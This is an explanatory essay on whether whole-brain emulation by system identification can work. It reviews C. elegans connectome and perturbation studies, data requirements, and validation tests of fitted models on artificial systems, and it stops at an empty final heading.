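The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimeter long. Every adult hermaphrodite, the sex that most laboratories study, has the same 302 neurons, and biologists have named each one. A team led by John White published their wiring in 1986, decades before a comparable map of a fly existed. If system identification can work on a whole nervous system, it should work on the worm first, but no model yet reproduces everything the worm does.

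In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) ask for one model that controls a simulated body and reproduces a fairly short list of behaviors: moving, steering, feeding, laying eggs, defecating and mating. Hundreds of copies of the model should also differ in behavior about as much as hundreds of worms do. They leave out learning because it takes longer than the experiments they have in mind.

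The 1986 map was also less complete than its reputation suggests. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports a major gap in the ventral cord, which contains many of the neurons that drive the body's muscles. Earlier attempts to fill it had assumed, without justification, that several reconstructed neurons were representative of others. Researchers now have about ten connectome datasets for the worm, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

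### OpenWorm and Nemaload

OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, set out to build the worm in software from published data. Its contributors used what biologists knew about the worm's muscles and the physics of its swimming, and began an inventory of the ion channels in its neurons. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* links parts of the planned model to the papers behind them, but those papers did not contain enough measurements of how strongly one neuron drives another. Haspel and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to estimate these strengths from behavior, or even from ongoing neural activity, because of degeneracy, which means that different sets of strengths can produce the same behavior or activity.

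At about the same time, David Dalrymple, then a graduate student, took the opposite approach with a project called Nemaload. Dalrymple planned to stimulate the neurons with light, record how the others responded, and work out each cell's function from the results. Dalrymple expected someone to solve the problem before 2020, but the project ended after a few years without producing a dataset of these responses.

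The plan was reasonable, but the tools of the time were inadequate. Experimenters who use light both to stimulate neurons and to film them must keep the filming light from activating the neurons. *TWISP* (2024), which describes a worm strain built for this purpose, explains that the usual combinations of light-sensitive proteins and fluorescent indicators work poorly for whole-brain experiments. Researchers also struggled to tell which glowing dot was which neuron. A strain with color-coded neurons made this much easier in 2021, as The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025) recounts. When researchers then compared whole-brain recordings with the connectome, they found no correlation.

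### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had planned. The team immobilized each worm, activated one neuron with a laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and filmed the calcium signals of the others. Every 30 seconds they moved on to another neuron, for up to 40 minutes per worm. Across 113 worms, they recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head. Counting A→B and B→A separately, 188 neurons form 35,156 pairs, and the team tested 23,433 of them, or about two-thirds. They tested some pairs once and others as many as 59 times.

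In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent of those tested, the second neuron responded consistently enough for the team to call the pair functionally connected. The true number is probably higher, because the statistical test was strict and many pairs had few trials. About 11 percent of these connections were inhibitory. The atlas describes effective connectivity, so the signal may have passed through other neurons between the two. On average, the shortest route through the wiring diagram between two functionally connected neurons was 2.1 synapses long.

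The team then simulated the same experiment in a model based on anatomy. It took the synaptic weights from the connectome and the signs from gene activity, and used common assumptions about how fast the neurons respond. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to have larger responses. Over all pairs, though, the agreement was very poor. The team measured it with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

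where both sums run over all the pairs. A perfect prediction gives 1. The result here was below 0, even after rescaling the predictions to fit as well as possible, so guessing the same average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When the team instead fitted the strength and sign of every known synapse to the measured responses, the agreement improved but was still poor.

Randi and colleagues acknowledge that some of this failure may come from wrong assumptions about timing and other cell properties. But part of the mismatch doesn't depend on any model. Many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to cells they were connected to only weakly and indirectly.

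Simulations built from the atlas's measured responses matched the correlations in the worm's spontaneous activity more closely than raw synapse counts or the anatomical model did.

The added genes slowed the worms in this experiment to an average of 0.02 millimeters per second during treatment with the drug that switched on the light-sensitive proteins, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Responses also varied so much that the same stimulation might excite a neuron in one trial and have no effect on it, or even inhibit it, in another.

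### Signals that bypass the synapses

One reason for the mismatch is that neurons can communicate without a synapse. They release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with a matching receptor. A wiring diagram does not show where these signals go.

Researchers have mapped the possible routes indirectly. They know from gene activity which peptides and receptors each neuron makes, and from laboratory tests which peptides activate which receptors. The number of possible peptide channels from neuron j to neuron i is then

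Mᵢⱼ = Σₚ Σᵣ Pⱼₚ·Bₚᵣ·Rᵢᵣ

Here Pⱼₚ is 1 if neuron j makes peptide p, Bₚᵣ is 1 if that peptide activates receptor r, and Rᵢᵣ is 1 if neuron i makes the receptor. All three are otherwise 0. For example, the neuron M3L makes the peptides FLP-4 and FLP-5, and URYVL makes a receptor for each, so M3L has at least two channels to URYVL. No synapse connects the two cells, but stimulating M3L produces a response in URYVL.

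In a map of the worm's "wireless" peptide network published in 2023, neurons have more possible peptide connections than synaptic ones on average, according to The Transmitter. The map infers these connections from gene activity, which doesn't show whether enough peptide reaches the receiving cell, how long it takes, or how strongly the cell reacts.

Randi and colleagues tested the importance of such signals in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some related chemicals. The clearest case was the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The anatomical model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to RID, but they responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. Among all pairs of neurons, the team found 53 that were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in mutants. That is about 4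 percent of the functional connections, but the screen would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses. Some of these signals took less than a second, so peptides can do more than slowly adjust a circuit.

The anatomical model agreed somewhat better with the mutants than with normal worms, as expected if peptides caused part of the mismatch. But the agreement was still poor, so peptides can't account for most of the mismatch.

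### Learning the weights from the responses

Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, used data from the same atlas and reached a more favorable conclusion about the wiring. Their gray-box model is a noisy linear network with weights W, like the one in the regression example above, plus an input for stimulation. Weights can be nonzero only where the worm has a synapse, and they fit the values to recordings of stimulated worms.

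The model can still predict responses between neurons that no synapse directly connects. If A excites B with a weight of 0.5 and B excites C with a weight of 0.5, a pulse of 1 in A produces a response of 0.25 in C two steps later. Each entry of the matrix Wᵏ gives one neuron's response to a pulse in another after k steps, summed over every route with k synapses. These routes include loops, such as when a neuron excites a neighbor that then inhibits it.

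The team stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with responses measured in worms that they had not used for fitting. The model predicted these responses 92 percent as well as measured responses from another group of worms did. Because worms differ, even measured responses predict those of another group imperfectly, so the score doesn't mean that the model explained 92 percent of the activity. If the correlation between two groups were 0.5, for instance, a score of 92 percent would correspond to a correlation of 0.46 between the model and the new worms.

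In control experiments, the model did much worse when the team shuffled the connectome but kept the same number of connections. Allowing connections that the connectome lacks did not improve its predictions. The real wiring therefore contains information that the model needs. Dhiman's test on the fly's visual system had found no evidence of this. The model also predicted the activity of neurons withheld from it, using the activity of the others.

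This seems hard to reconcile with the atlas paper, in which predictions agreed poorly with measurements even after the weights were fitted. The results differ partly because Creamer and colleagues judged their model against how reproducible the responses are, while Randi and colleagues compared predicted and measured amplitudes directly. The atlas paper's fit also relied on simplifying assumptions about the dynamics.

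Peptides may still be important despite this result. Most neurons in the worm's head are only a few synapses apart, so a fitted model may imitate a peptide signal by sending it along a chain of synapses. Creamer told The Transmitter that wireless signaling may be very important for individual connections, and that variability between animals could hide some of it. In the same article, Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, pointed out that nobody can tell where the causality in the model comes from, and suggested testing a well-understood part of the connectome, such as a sensory pathway.

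Other researchers have modeled only part of the network. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) simulated a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. They stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the results with the atlas. Without input, the network settled into a state in which the forward neurons were more active than the reversal neurons. A small model is easier to understand, but it doesn't explain how the rest of the nervous system drives the core.

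### A simulated worm that finds food

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is the most ambitious attempt to connect a detailed model of the neurons to a body. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into compartments. The team fitted neuron models to electrical recordings from a few representative cells, took the connections from the connectome, and adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium recordings. The simulated brain controls a soft body in a three-dimensional fluid, and the simulated worm zigzags toward food much as a real one does.

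The model is fitted to equal-time correlations, which are not enough to determine its weights. It also covers only movement toward an attractant, not egg laying, mating or other behaviors. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) therefore describes it as a model of one behavioral regime rather than a complete digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model's wiring matters. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm connectome to a simulated fly's body. They fed the connectome the fly's sensory signals and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly, even though worms have no legs. To show that BAAIWorm's wiring matters, a modeler would have to change the wiring and find that the simulated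 worm's path changes in the same way as that of a real mutant with the same wiring change.

### A plan for 90,000 worms

Haspel and colleagues propose to measure every neuron's input-output function, which describes how its activity depends on the activity of all the cells that influence it, through synapses or otherwise. A computer would then connect these functions to one another and to a simulated body. They would collect the data by stimulating many combinations of neurons, because the interactions measured so far are averages based on the assumption that each neuron simply adds up its inputs.

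To estimate how much data this would take, they start from the number of unknowns in one neuron's function, K. A neuron with 30 inputs that just added them up would have 30 unknowns. If any two inputs could interact, K would be closer to 1,000, and with many three-way interactions it might be 100,000. They settle on 10,000 but stress that nobody knows the right figure. The recording time is

T = c²·K·t₀

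where t₀ is the time needed to determine a single unknown, about 10 seconds, and c is a penalty for correlated inputs, which are hard to tell apart. Haspel and colleagues assume that stimulating neurons at random would keep c to at most 3. With K at 10,000, T is 9 × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds. They give this as 250 days, but it is actually 250 hours. Since the microscope would film all the neurons at once, the same hours count for every neuron.

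| Unknowns per neuron (K) | Recording time | Worms, at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 hours | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 250 hours | 90,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 hours | 900,000 |

The plan depends on automation because nobody could put 90,000 worms under a microscope by hand. Tiny fluid channels would place ten paralyzed worms side by side in the field of view. Each neuron would have a small chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein. If that chance is 1 in 150, the average worm would have two such neurons, and about 13 percent of worms would have none and serve as controls. A flash of light over the whole animal would then stimulate a different combination of neurons in each worm, with no need to aim a laser. Afterward, the team would enlarge the tissue of some worms with a swelling gel, a technique called expansion microscopy, to map their wiring and molecules.

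The atlas draws on at most 75 hours of recordings, 40 minutes from each of 113 worms, which is nearly a third of the estimate. But at one stimulation every 30 seconds, that is at most about 9,000 stimulations, all of single neurons, while the worm has 45,451 possible pairs of neurons and about 4.5 million possible groups of three. Randi and colleagues say that future work has to stimulate several neurons at once to reveal how inputs interact.

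By late 2025, most of the plan had not been carried out. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, write that the existing datasets are too small to build a model of the whole worm. The datasets also come from different animals, which makes it difficult to combine wiring, molecules and activity. Boyden and Körding, who both worked on the 2023 proposal, argue that the tools for stimulating, recording and mapping now work at the scale of the whole worm. Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data*, converted recordings that different laboratories had stored in incompatible formats into a common one. This makes it easier to train a model on all of them, but it doesn't provide wiring, molecules and activity from the same animal.

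### Is the worm unusually hard for its size?

In some ways the worm is harder to model than you would expect from its 302 neurons. Most of them don't fire spikes, so standard spiking models don't seem to fit them, as Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2013) point out in *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations*. In these graded neurons, the voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the amount of transmitter the synapses release changes with it. A modeler can record a spiking neuron's output as a list of times, but a graded neuron's exact voltage matters at each moment. Some of the worm's neurons do fire spikes, and at least one type carries different signals in different parts of the same fiber, so a single number per neuron may not be enough.

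Electrodes would measure a neuron's voltage directly, but the cells are only a few micrometers wide and the experimenter has to cut the worm open to reach them. Most data therefore come from calcium imaging, which measures voltage indirectly. Because the worm's neural signals are slow, a microscope's low speed is less of a problem, and Haspel and colleagues think 10 images a second might be enough.

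The worm also has few neurons of each type. Anatomists sort its 302 neurons into 118 classes, on average fewer than three per class. A modeler therefore can't eliminate many parameters by giving all neurons of a type the same properties, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's visual system. But the modeler can pool measurements of the same named neuron from thousands of worms, which isn't possible for most neurons in a mammal.

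Pooling data from different worms works only to the extent that the worms are alike. In *Neural Interactome*, Kim, Leahy and Shlizerman (2019) put the reproducibility of connections between animals at more than 75 percent, which leaves room for substantial differences. Suppose a signal passes through two synapses in a row, with strengths of 2 and 0.5 in one worm and 0.5 and 2 in another. Both worms pass the signal on unchanged, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. A model with the average strengths, 1.25 and 1.25, would amplify it by 56 percent and match neither worm. Haspel and colleagues want to avoid this by measuring how the parameters vary and running many simulations with different values. But each simulation has to combine strengths that occur together in the same animal, and ten seconds of data per worm may not be enough to identify those combinations.

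A worm also changes during the experiment. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) notes that worms can learn within a minute-long trial, so a fixed map averaged over trials can't explain how behavior changes over seconds to minutes. Very short experiments reduce this problem, but they leave learning out of the model.

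### Does the record count against the method?

The worm's wiring has been available for forty years, but system identification has not been tried on it for all that time. The failure to emulate its 302 neurons is therefore not a strong argument against emulating a mouse, though skeptics of brain emulation are reasonable to raise it.

For most of those years, however, modelers had a wiring diagram but very little data on how the neurons affect one another. They could not reliably identify the neurons in a whole-brain recording until 2021, and the first systematic data from stimulating neurons came out in 2023. Creamer and colleagues posted their model in 2024, and it predicted the responses of new worms nearly as well as the variation between worms allowed. A shortage of data explains this timing much better than a failure of the method does. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues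 estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Still, any failure can be blamed on too little data, so it matters what would count against that explanation. The existing success is on an easy version of the problem, in which the worm lies still and the experimenter activates one neuron. A harder test would be to fit a model to the responses when one or two neurons are stimulated, then predict how new worms respond when three are. Boyden and Körding suggest removing an ion channel from the model and comparing the result with a worm whose genes have been edited to lack that channel. If a model fitted to 90,000 worms failed such tests, the neurons might have more than 10,000 unknowns each, and the obvious next step would be an experiment ten times larger. If the larger dataset did not improve the predictions, it would be hard to keep blaming a lack of data.

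## If a model predicts the activity, has it found the mechanism?

Researchers cannot check a fitted model of a worm or a fly against the animal's true mechanism, because that mechanism is still unknown. They can look up the mechanism of an artificial system, so several teams have tried the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, artificial neural networks and simulated animals to see whether models that predict well also describe correctly how the system works.

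### A microprocessor as the test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The Visual6502 group had photographed the silicon of a nearly identical chip from the Atari game console and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. A simulation based on this map gives the voltage on every wire and can run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as an animal's behaviors, and counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike.

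"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two. These transistors have no special connection to any game. Each does only a small part of a simple operation, such as adding two digits, even if removing it stops only Donkey Kong.

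Other standard methods did little better. The switching rates of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although those transistors have no direct role in setting it. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal, correctly showed that the chip's registers influence its accumulator (both are small memory stores), but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six shared patterns, some followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, which are real signals but don't explain how the chip computes.

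Jonas and Kording were looking for the kind of explanation an engineering student learns, in terms of instructions, registers and arithmetic. Emulation doesn't require that explanation, and by its standard the chip is a success for connectomics, because the wiring map and the rule for a single transistor were enough to simulate it perfectly. But the chip has only one type of transistor, with a rule engineers already knew, while a brain has many types of neurons whose rules someone still has to measure. Jonas and Kording also recorded the chip only while the games were starting up, so their data missed much of what it can do.

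### Picking the right network from a lineup

Many neuroscientists judge how well an artificial network models the visual cortex by how well it predicts recordings from monkeys. Very different networks often score about the same. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) compared 15 networks on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for such predictions. The scores had a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas. They then asked whether the right network could be identified from such scores if it were among the candidates.

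To find out, they used an artificial network in place of the monkey. They recorded how 3,000 units in each of its layers responded to 3,200 images, and compared these responses with those of six candidate networks. One candidate had the same architecture as the recorded network, but its training had usually started from different random weights.

They used two scores. The first predicts each target unit as a weighted sum of the candidate's units and measures how well the predictions correlate with the real responses. The second, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two sets of responses as a whole:

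CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y hold the candidate's and the target's responses to every image, and the double bars give the overall size of a matrix. The score is 1 if the two sets of responses are the same except for a rotation and a change of scale.

With the regression score, the right architecture scored highest for most layers but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, the highest score went to CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who trusted this score would have concluded that the "brain" contained feedback loops. The right architecture had the highest CKA score each time, sometimes by a small margin, and the margin grew when the team recorded every unit.

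Distinguishing between broad types of network, such as convolutional and attention-based, was harder. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, while attention lets each part of an image draw on any other part. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 attention-based ones, and the scores overlapped so much that the answer could depend on which networks a researcher happened to choose.

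Both scores can fail to distinguish two networks with different wiring. Suppose one network has two units with activities a and b, and the other has two units with activities a + b and a − b. Any weighted sum of the first pair is also a weighted sum of the second, so the two networks get the same regression score for every target. Their CKA with each other is exactly 1.

The conditions were also much better than in any real experiment, since the data had no noise and the right architecture was always among the candidates. Pictures of objects and natural scenes separated the candidates better than textures and noise did. Models may also have little room left to improve on the benchmark, because AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Changing the score is unlikely to solve the problem. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares regression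 with a close relative of CKA on simulated responses, and neither method is always better at finding the model that generated them.

### A simulated fish with a known circuit

Lueckmann and colleagues set a harder test, with a circuit that changes over time and controls a body. They used simZFish, a simulation of a larval zebrafish that swims in virtual water and, like the real fish, follows moving patterns. The part of its visual circuit that they modeled has 36 units. Eight units in the early pretectum receive signals from the eyes, 24 units in the late pretectum combine the signals from both sides, and four command units control swimming and turning. Each early unit follows the equation

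h(t) = (1 − α)·h(t−1) + α·(input from the eye)

in steps of 1 millisecond. The rate α is 0.01 at rest and 0.002 during a burst of swimming, which helps the fish ignore the visual motion that its own tail beats cause. The late units have no memory, so their activity depends only on what the early units are doing at that moment.

The team simulated 400 seconds of activity under four stimuli. The pattern moved outward for both eyes, inward for both, outward for the left eye and inward for the right, or the reverse. They fitted the models to activity under three of the stimuli and held out the fourth. Each model had to predict the activity of all 36 units for 256 milliseconds, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

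When the team ran the true circuit without the signals from the eyes, it predicted activity less accurately than a baseline that assumes nothing will change. Suppose a steady input holds an early unit at 0.5. Without that input, the true equation multiplies the unit's activity by 0.99 at every step, so after 256 steps it predicts 0.04. The baseline correctly predicts 0.5. A modeler who chose between the two by accuracy would have rejected the true circuit. When the team added the signals from the eyes, the true circuit's error fell to the level of rounding error.

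The team then searched for models automatically. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote each candidate as a short program, and the search software trained and scored it, then picked a promising program for the language model to modify. Each search produced up to 500 programs. On the familiar stimuli, the best one was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods. It did much worse on the held-out stimulus, although the prompt contained a warning that the test would include new patterns. Only the combination of motion directions was new in that stimulus, since each eye had already seen both directions during fitting.

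To see what had gone wrong, the team computed each model's effective connectivity,

Jᵢⱼ = ∂aᵢ(t+1) / ∂aⱼ(t)

which is how much a small change in unit j changes unit i one step later. In the true circuit, the late units respond to the early ones. In the best unconstrained model, they mostly responded to one another. This works as a shortcut because the early units change slowly. If an early unit A fades by 1 percent per step and a late unit B copies it, then B also fades by 1 percent per step. A model that computes B from B's own past will predict it perfectly until a new stimulus makes A do something else.

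In a second search, the team gave the language model a list of which early units connect to which late units, but not the strengths or signs of the connections. The best model from this search was far more accurate on the held-out stimulus. Its error in effective connectivity was less than a thirtieth of the unconstrained model's, and its error in the response to a sudden push was less than a fifth. Its connections also had the correct signs, excitatory or inhibitory. This agrees with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that wiring and recordings together can determine dynamics that wiring alone does not.

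However, besides the wiring map, the prompt specified which visual signal drives each early unit, that swimming changes the dynamics, and that the late units do not depend on their own past. The last hint ruled out predicting the late units from their own past, as the unconstrained model had done. A real connectome would show that the late units don't connect to one another, but it would not show each unit's time constant, which determines whether its activity depends on its own past. Some of the 30-fold improvement may therefore come from information that no connectome contains.

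The circuit is also tiny, and the modelers had noiseless recordings of every unit and the exact signals from the eyes. Lueckmann and colleagues leave the problems of noise and unrecorded units for future work. For real recordings, such as those in their zebrafish benchmark ZAPBench, they recommend giving models the activity of the sensory neurons and testing the models on new kinds of stimuli.

### Right values, wrong equations

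A model can track a hidden variable accurately and still have the wrong equation for it. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) simulated 2,600 recordings of the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron and trained models on the current and voltage alone, withholding the gates m, h and n. Each model had several hidden variables of its own, and after training the team fitted a decoder that estimates the gates from these variables and the voltage. They then checked whether the decoded gates had the right values and whether they changed at the rate the true equations require.

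The results for m, the fast sodium gate, under voltage clamp were:

| Source of the estimate | R² for the value of m | R² for its rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage alone | 0.976 | |
| Voltage and 3 hidden variables | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| Voltage and 5 hidden variables | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| Voltage and 6 hidden variables | 0.994 | 0.11 |

The first row explains part of the gap. Because m follows the voltage so quickly, anyone who knows the voltage can estimate m well without a model of the gate. Suppose an experimenter switches the voltage between two levels every 10 milliseconds, and m settles at 0.1 for one level and 0.9 for the other, with a time constant of 0.2 milliseconds. A decoder that uses only the voltage jumps to the final value immediately. It is wrong for less than a millisecond after each switch, so its R² for m is about 0.96. But its estimate stays constant between switches,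 while the real gate is still opening or closing, so its R² for the rate of change is 0.

The gate's speed also magnifies small errors. In the true equation, m's rate of change is its distance from its target divided by the time constant τ, so if the decoded m is off by e, the rate computed from it is off by e/τ. With a time constant of 0.2 milliseconds, an error of 0.02 in m becomes an error of 0.1 per millisecond in its rate. The model's own equation may also differ from the true one, and this second error can cancel the first or add to it. Two models with almost the same values for m can therefore have very different rates.

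It is possible to pass the test. Zang and colleagues rewrote the true gates in other coordinates and put them through the same procedure, and the rewritten gates scored 0.995 and 0.970 on the rate of m. A very different type of network predicted the neuron's responses better than the original models but had the same problem, scoring 0.993 on the value and about 0.41 on the rate. These results come from one simulated neuron with fixed parameters, so the gap between the value and rate scores may be larger or smaller in real cells. The rates matter more than the values for an emulation, because it has to compute its own next state and can't read it from a recording.

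The team also compared models with and without access to the experimenter's command signal. Both kinds decoded the gates about equally well on new types of recordings, but under voltage clamp the R² for the rate of change was 0.63 with the command and −0.12 without it. Similarly, in the simulated fish, even the true circuit was useless without the signals from the eyes.

### Predicting what happens when a brain area goes silent

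Lueckmann and colleagues cite similar evidence from work on the mouse cortex, in which neuroscientists tested models on optogenetic perturbations that they had not used to fit the models. The neuroscientists started with two simulated circuits, each with 250 spiking neurons in area A and 250 in area B. In one circuit, signals travel only from A to B, and in the other, they also travel from B to A. The two circuits produced almost the same activity, as the chain and the fork did.

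Researchers fitted two kinds of network to the spikes. The generic network allowed any connection between any units. The biological network had spiking neurons that obeyed Dale's law, inhibitory connections that stayed within one area, and few connections between areas. The generic network matched ordinary trials better, including new ones. The researchers then switched area B on or off in the models and the true circuits, and compared how the chance of a response in area A changed. The generic network's predicted change was off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, and the biological network's by 7.

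They removed one constraint at a time and found that Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement, while spiking neurons and sparse connections made little difference. The first two probably matter partly because experimenters silence an area by shining light on its inhibitory neurons. If a model contains inhibitory connections from area B to area A that don't exist in the brain, stimulating B's inhibitory neurons will wrongly suppress A as well.

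The team repeated the test with recordings from mice that had learned to lick after a touch on a whisker. Each network had 1,500 neurons from six cortical areas and predicted how silencing each area would change the chance of a lick. The biological network's predictions were off by 16 percentage points on average, and the generic network did significantly worse. For three of the six areas, the biological network underestimated the effect of silencing. The constraints that helped came from textbook facts about cell types, so modelers can use them without waiting for a connectome of the mouse brain.

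### What should a model have to pass?

Perturbations are necessary because some parameters leave no trace in passive recordings. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, use a simple system with two resting states:

dx/dt = −(a·x³ − c·x − d) + b·u + noise

If nobody applies an input, u is zero and b drops out of the equation, so two brains with different values of b would behave identically until someone stimulated them. García Alanis and colleagues propose judging a model by its forecasts, by whether it has the right dynamical structure, such as the number and position of the resting states, and by its response to perturbations not used to calibrate it. In their simulations, networks trained on stimulated systems adapted to a new system better than networks trained on passive ones when only two to five measurements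 of the new system were available. The simulations had no measurement noise or hidden variables.

Testing a model on new kinds of stimuli is also useful, but passing doesn't prove that the model has the right mechanism, because a black-box model trained on enough varied data may pass too. García Alanis and colleagues cite a large network, trained on recordings from many mice, that predicted responses to kinds of stimuli that were not in its training data.

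A correct prediction is therefore better evidence for a mechanism when a rival model fails to make it. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested the 50 copies of Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model on visual illusions, including reverse-phi, in which a pattern seems to move backward because light and dark swap at every step. Many of the copies responded to reverse-phi as a fly would, at least at some speeds. But so did ordinary convolutional networks that had learned the same task without any fly wiring, so this success is weak evidence that the wiring produces the response.

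Real flies also turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of repeated ramps from light to dark. Before running the test, Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 copies would respond in the same direction as a fly. Only 3 did so for each version of the pattern, and no copy did so for both. The convolutional networks failed too. The copies also differed in how they worked. Silencing the output of the motion-detecting cells T4 and T5 largely abolished the response to motion in 40 copies but not in the other 10, so anyone who studied a single copy might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the fly.

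Scores based on perturbations can mislead as well. Researchers who study how AI models compute often look for the small set of parts responsible for a behavior and judge each candidate set by perturbing the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) applies this approach to artificial networks whose mechanisms are known. In some cases, a candidate scored higher than the true mechanism even though it reproduced the behavior less well.

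Under a reasonable standard, modelers would first test the fitting method on an artificial system with the same amount of noise and the same share of unrecorded cells as the animal data, to check that it finds the right answer. After fitting the real data, they would fix the model and publish its predictions for new kinds of stimuli and perturbations. They would then compare its errors with those of a model that lacks the proposed mechanism, and with the differences between animals. Creamer and colleagues' worm model meets part of this standard, because the team tested it on new worms and against shuffled wiring, but the test used the same kind of stimulation as the fit.

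### Synthetic brains for testing methods

Koene has since helped develop a public contest for testing methods in this way. *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes the contest planned by the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that works on brain emulation. The foundation's software grows virtual brain tissue with an extended version of NETMORPH, gives the circuit a function, and generates the data an experimenter would collect from it, such as electron microscope images. Contestants use the data to try to reconstruct a working circuit. The organizers, who know the true circuit, score the result on how closely its structure and dynamics match those of the true circuit and on whether it performs the original function.

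The data sets become more realistic with each level, much as computer vision researchers might start with plain letters before moving on to partly hidden objects. Carboncopies calls the step from brain data to model parameters "translation", and hopes to show contestants exactly where their translations went wrong. In December 2025, Carboncopies (2025) said the contest was approaching its launch.

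Synthetic tissue contains only what its makers thought to include, which limits what the contest can establish. A synthetic worm built from the 1986 wiring diagram would probably have had no neuropeptides. A method could have reconstructed that worm perfectly and still failed to predict how a real worm responds to stimulation of the neuron RID. Carboncopies also tells contestants which simplifications each data set contains and what to assume when interpreting it. Experimenters with real tissue have no such list, and Das and Fiete showed how badly inference can fail when the assumed equations are slightly wrong.

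The contest is still worthwhile because a method that can't recover a simplified circuit from clean data is unlikely to recover a real one. Success only justifies testing the method on real tissue, and Carboncopies says that the synthetic data are not meant to replace biological data. The organizers could make success more meaningful by adding an unannounced mechanism, such as a slow chemical signal between unconnected cells, and seeing which contestants notice that something is missing from their models. They could also include systems that nobody designed as a test for neuroscience, such as Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, whose designers had no reason to make it fit a neuroscientist's assumptions.

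## What would have to be measured in a whole brain, and how far off is it?

Work on worms, flies and artificial networks suggests collecting a wiring map, recordings of nearly every neuron that are fast enough to separate the spikes, and responses to stimulation, preferably all from the same animal. Nobody has all of this for any species. The table shows how far researchers had come by late 2026.

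| | Neurons | Synapses | Share recorded at once | Measurements per second | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | About 6,200 | About 50% | About 2 | Complete, about ten datasets |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 to 140,000 | No settled total | 50 to 80% | About 1 | Complete draft, proofreading unfinished |
| Fly | 140,000 (166,000 with nerve cord) | 50 million (125 million with nerve cord) | Tens of thousands of neurons | 1 to 30 | Complete for both sexes |
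| Mouse | 70 million | About 200 billion | About 1% | 1 to 30 | 1 cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 260 to 520 trillion | Less than 1 in 10 million | 10,000 or more | 1 cubic millimeter, 0.00007% of the brain |

Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The mouse synapse count assumes that the whole brain has the same synapse density as the mapped piece of cortex. The human synapse count follows from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which implies 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron. Human recordings are fast because they use electrodes, but electrodes record at most a few thousand cells.

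The fly has the most complete maps of any animal with more than a few hundred neurons. FlyWire, which mapped a female's brain, lists 139,255 proofread neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that a map that adds the nerve cord appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections for the male's brain and nerve cord. That is only 19 percent more neurons than in the FlyWire map but more than twice as many synapses, so part of the difference probably comes from how the teams counted.

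### How much data a brain produces

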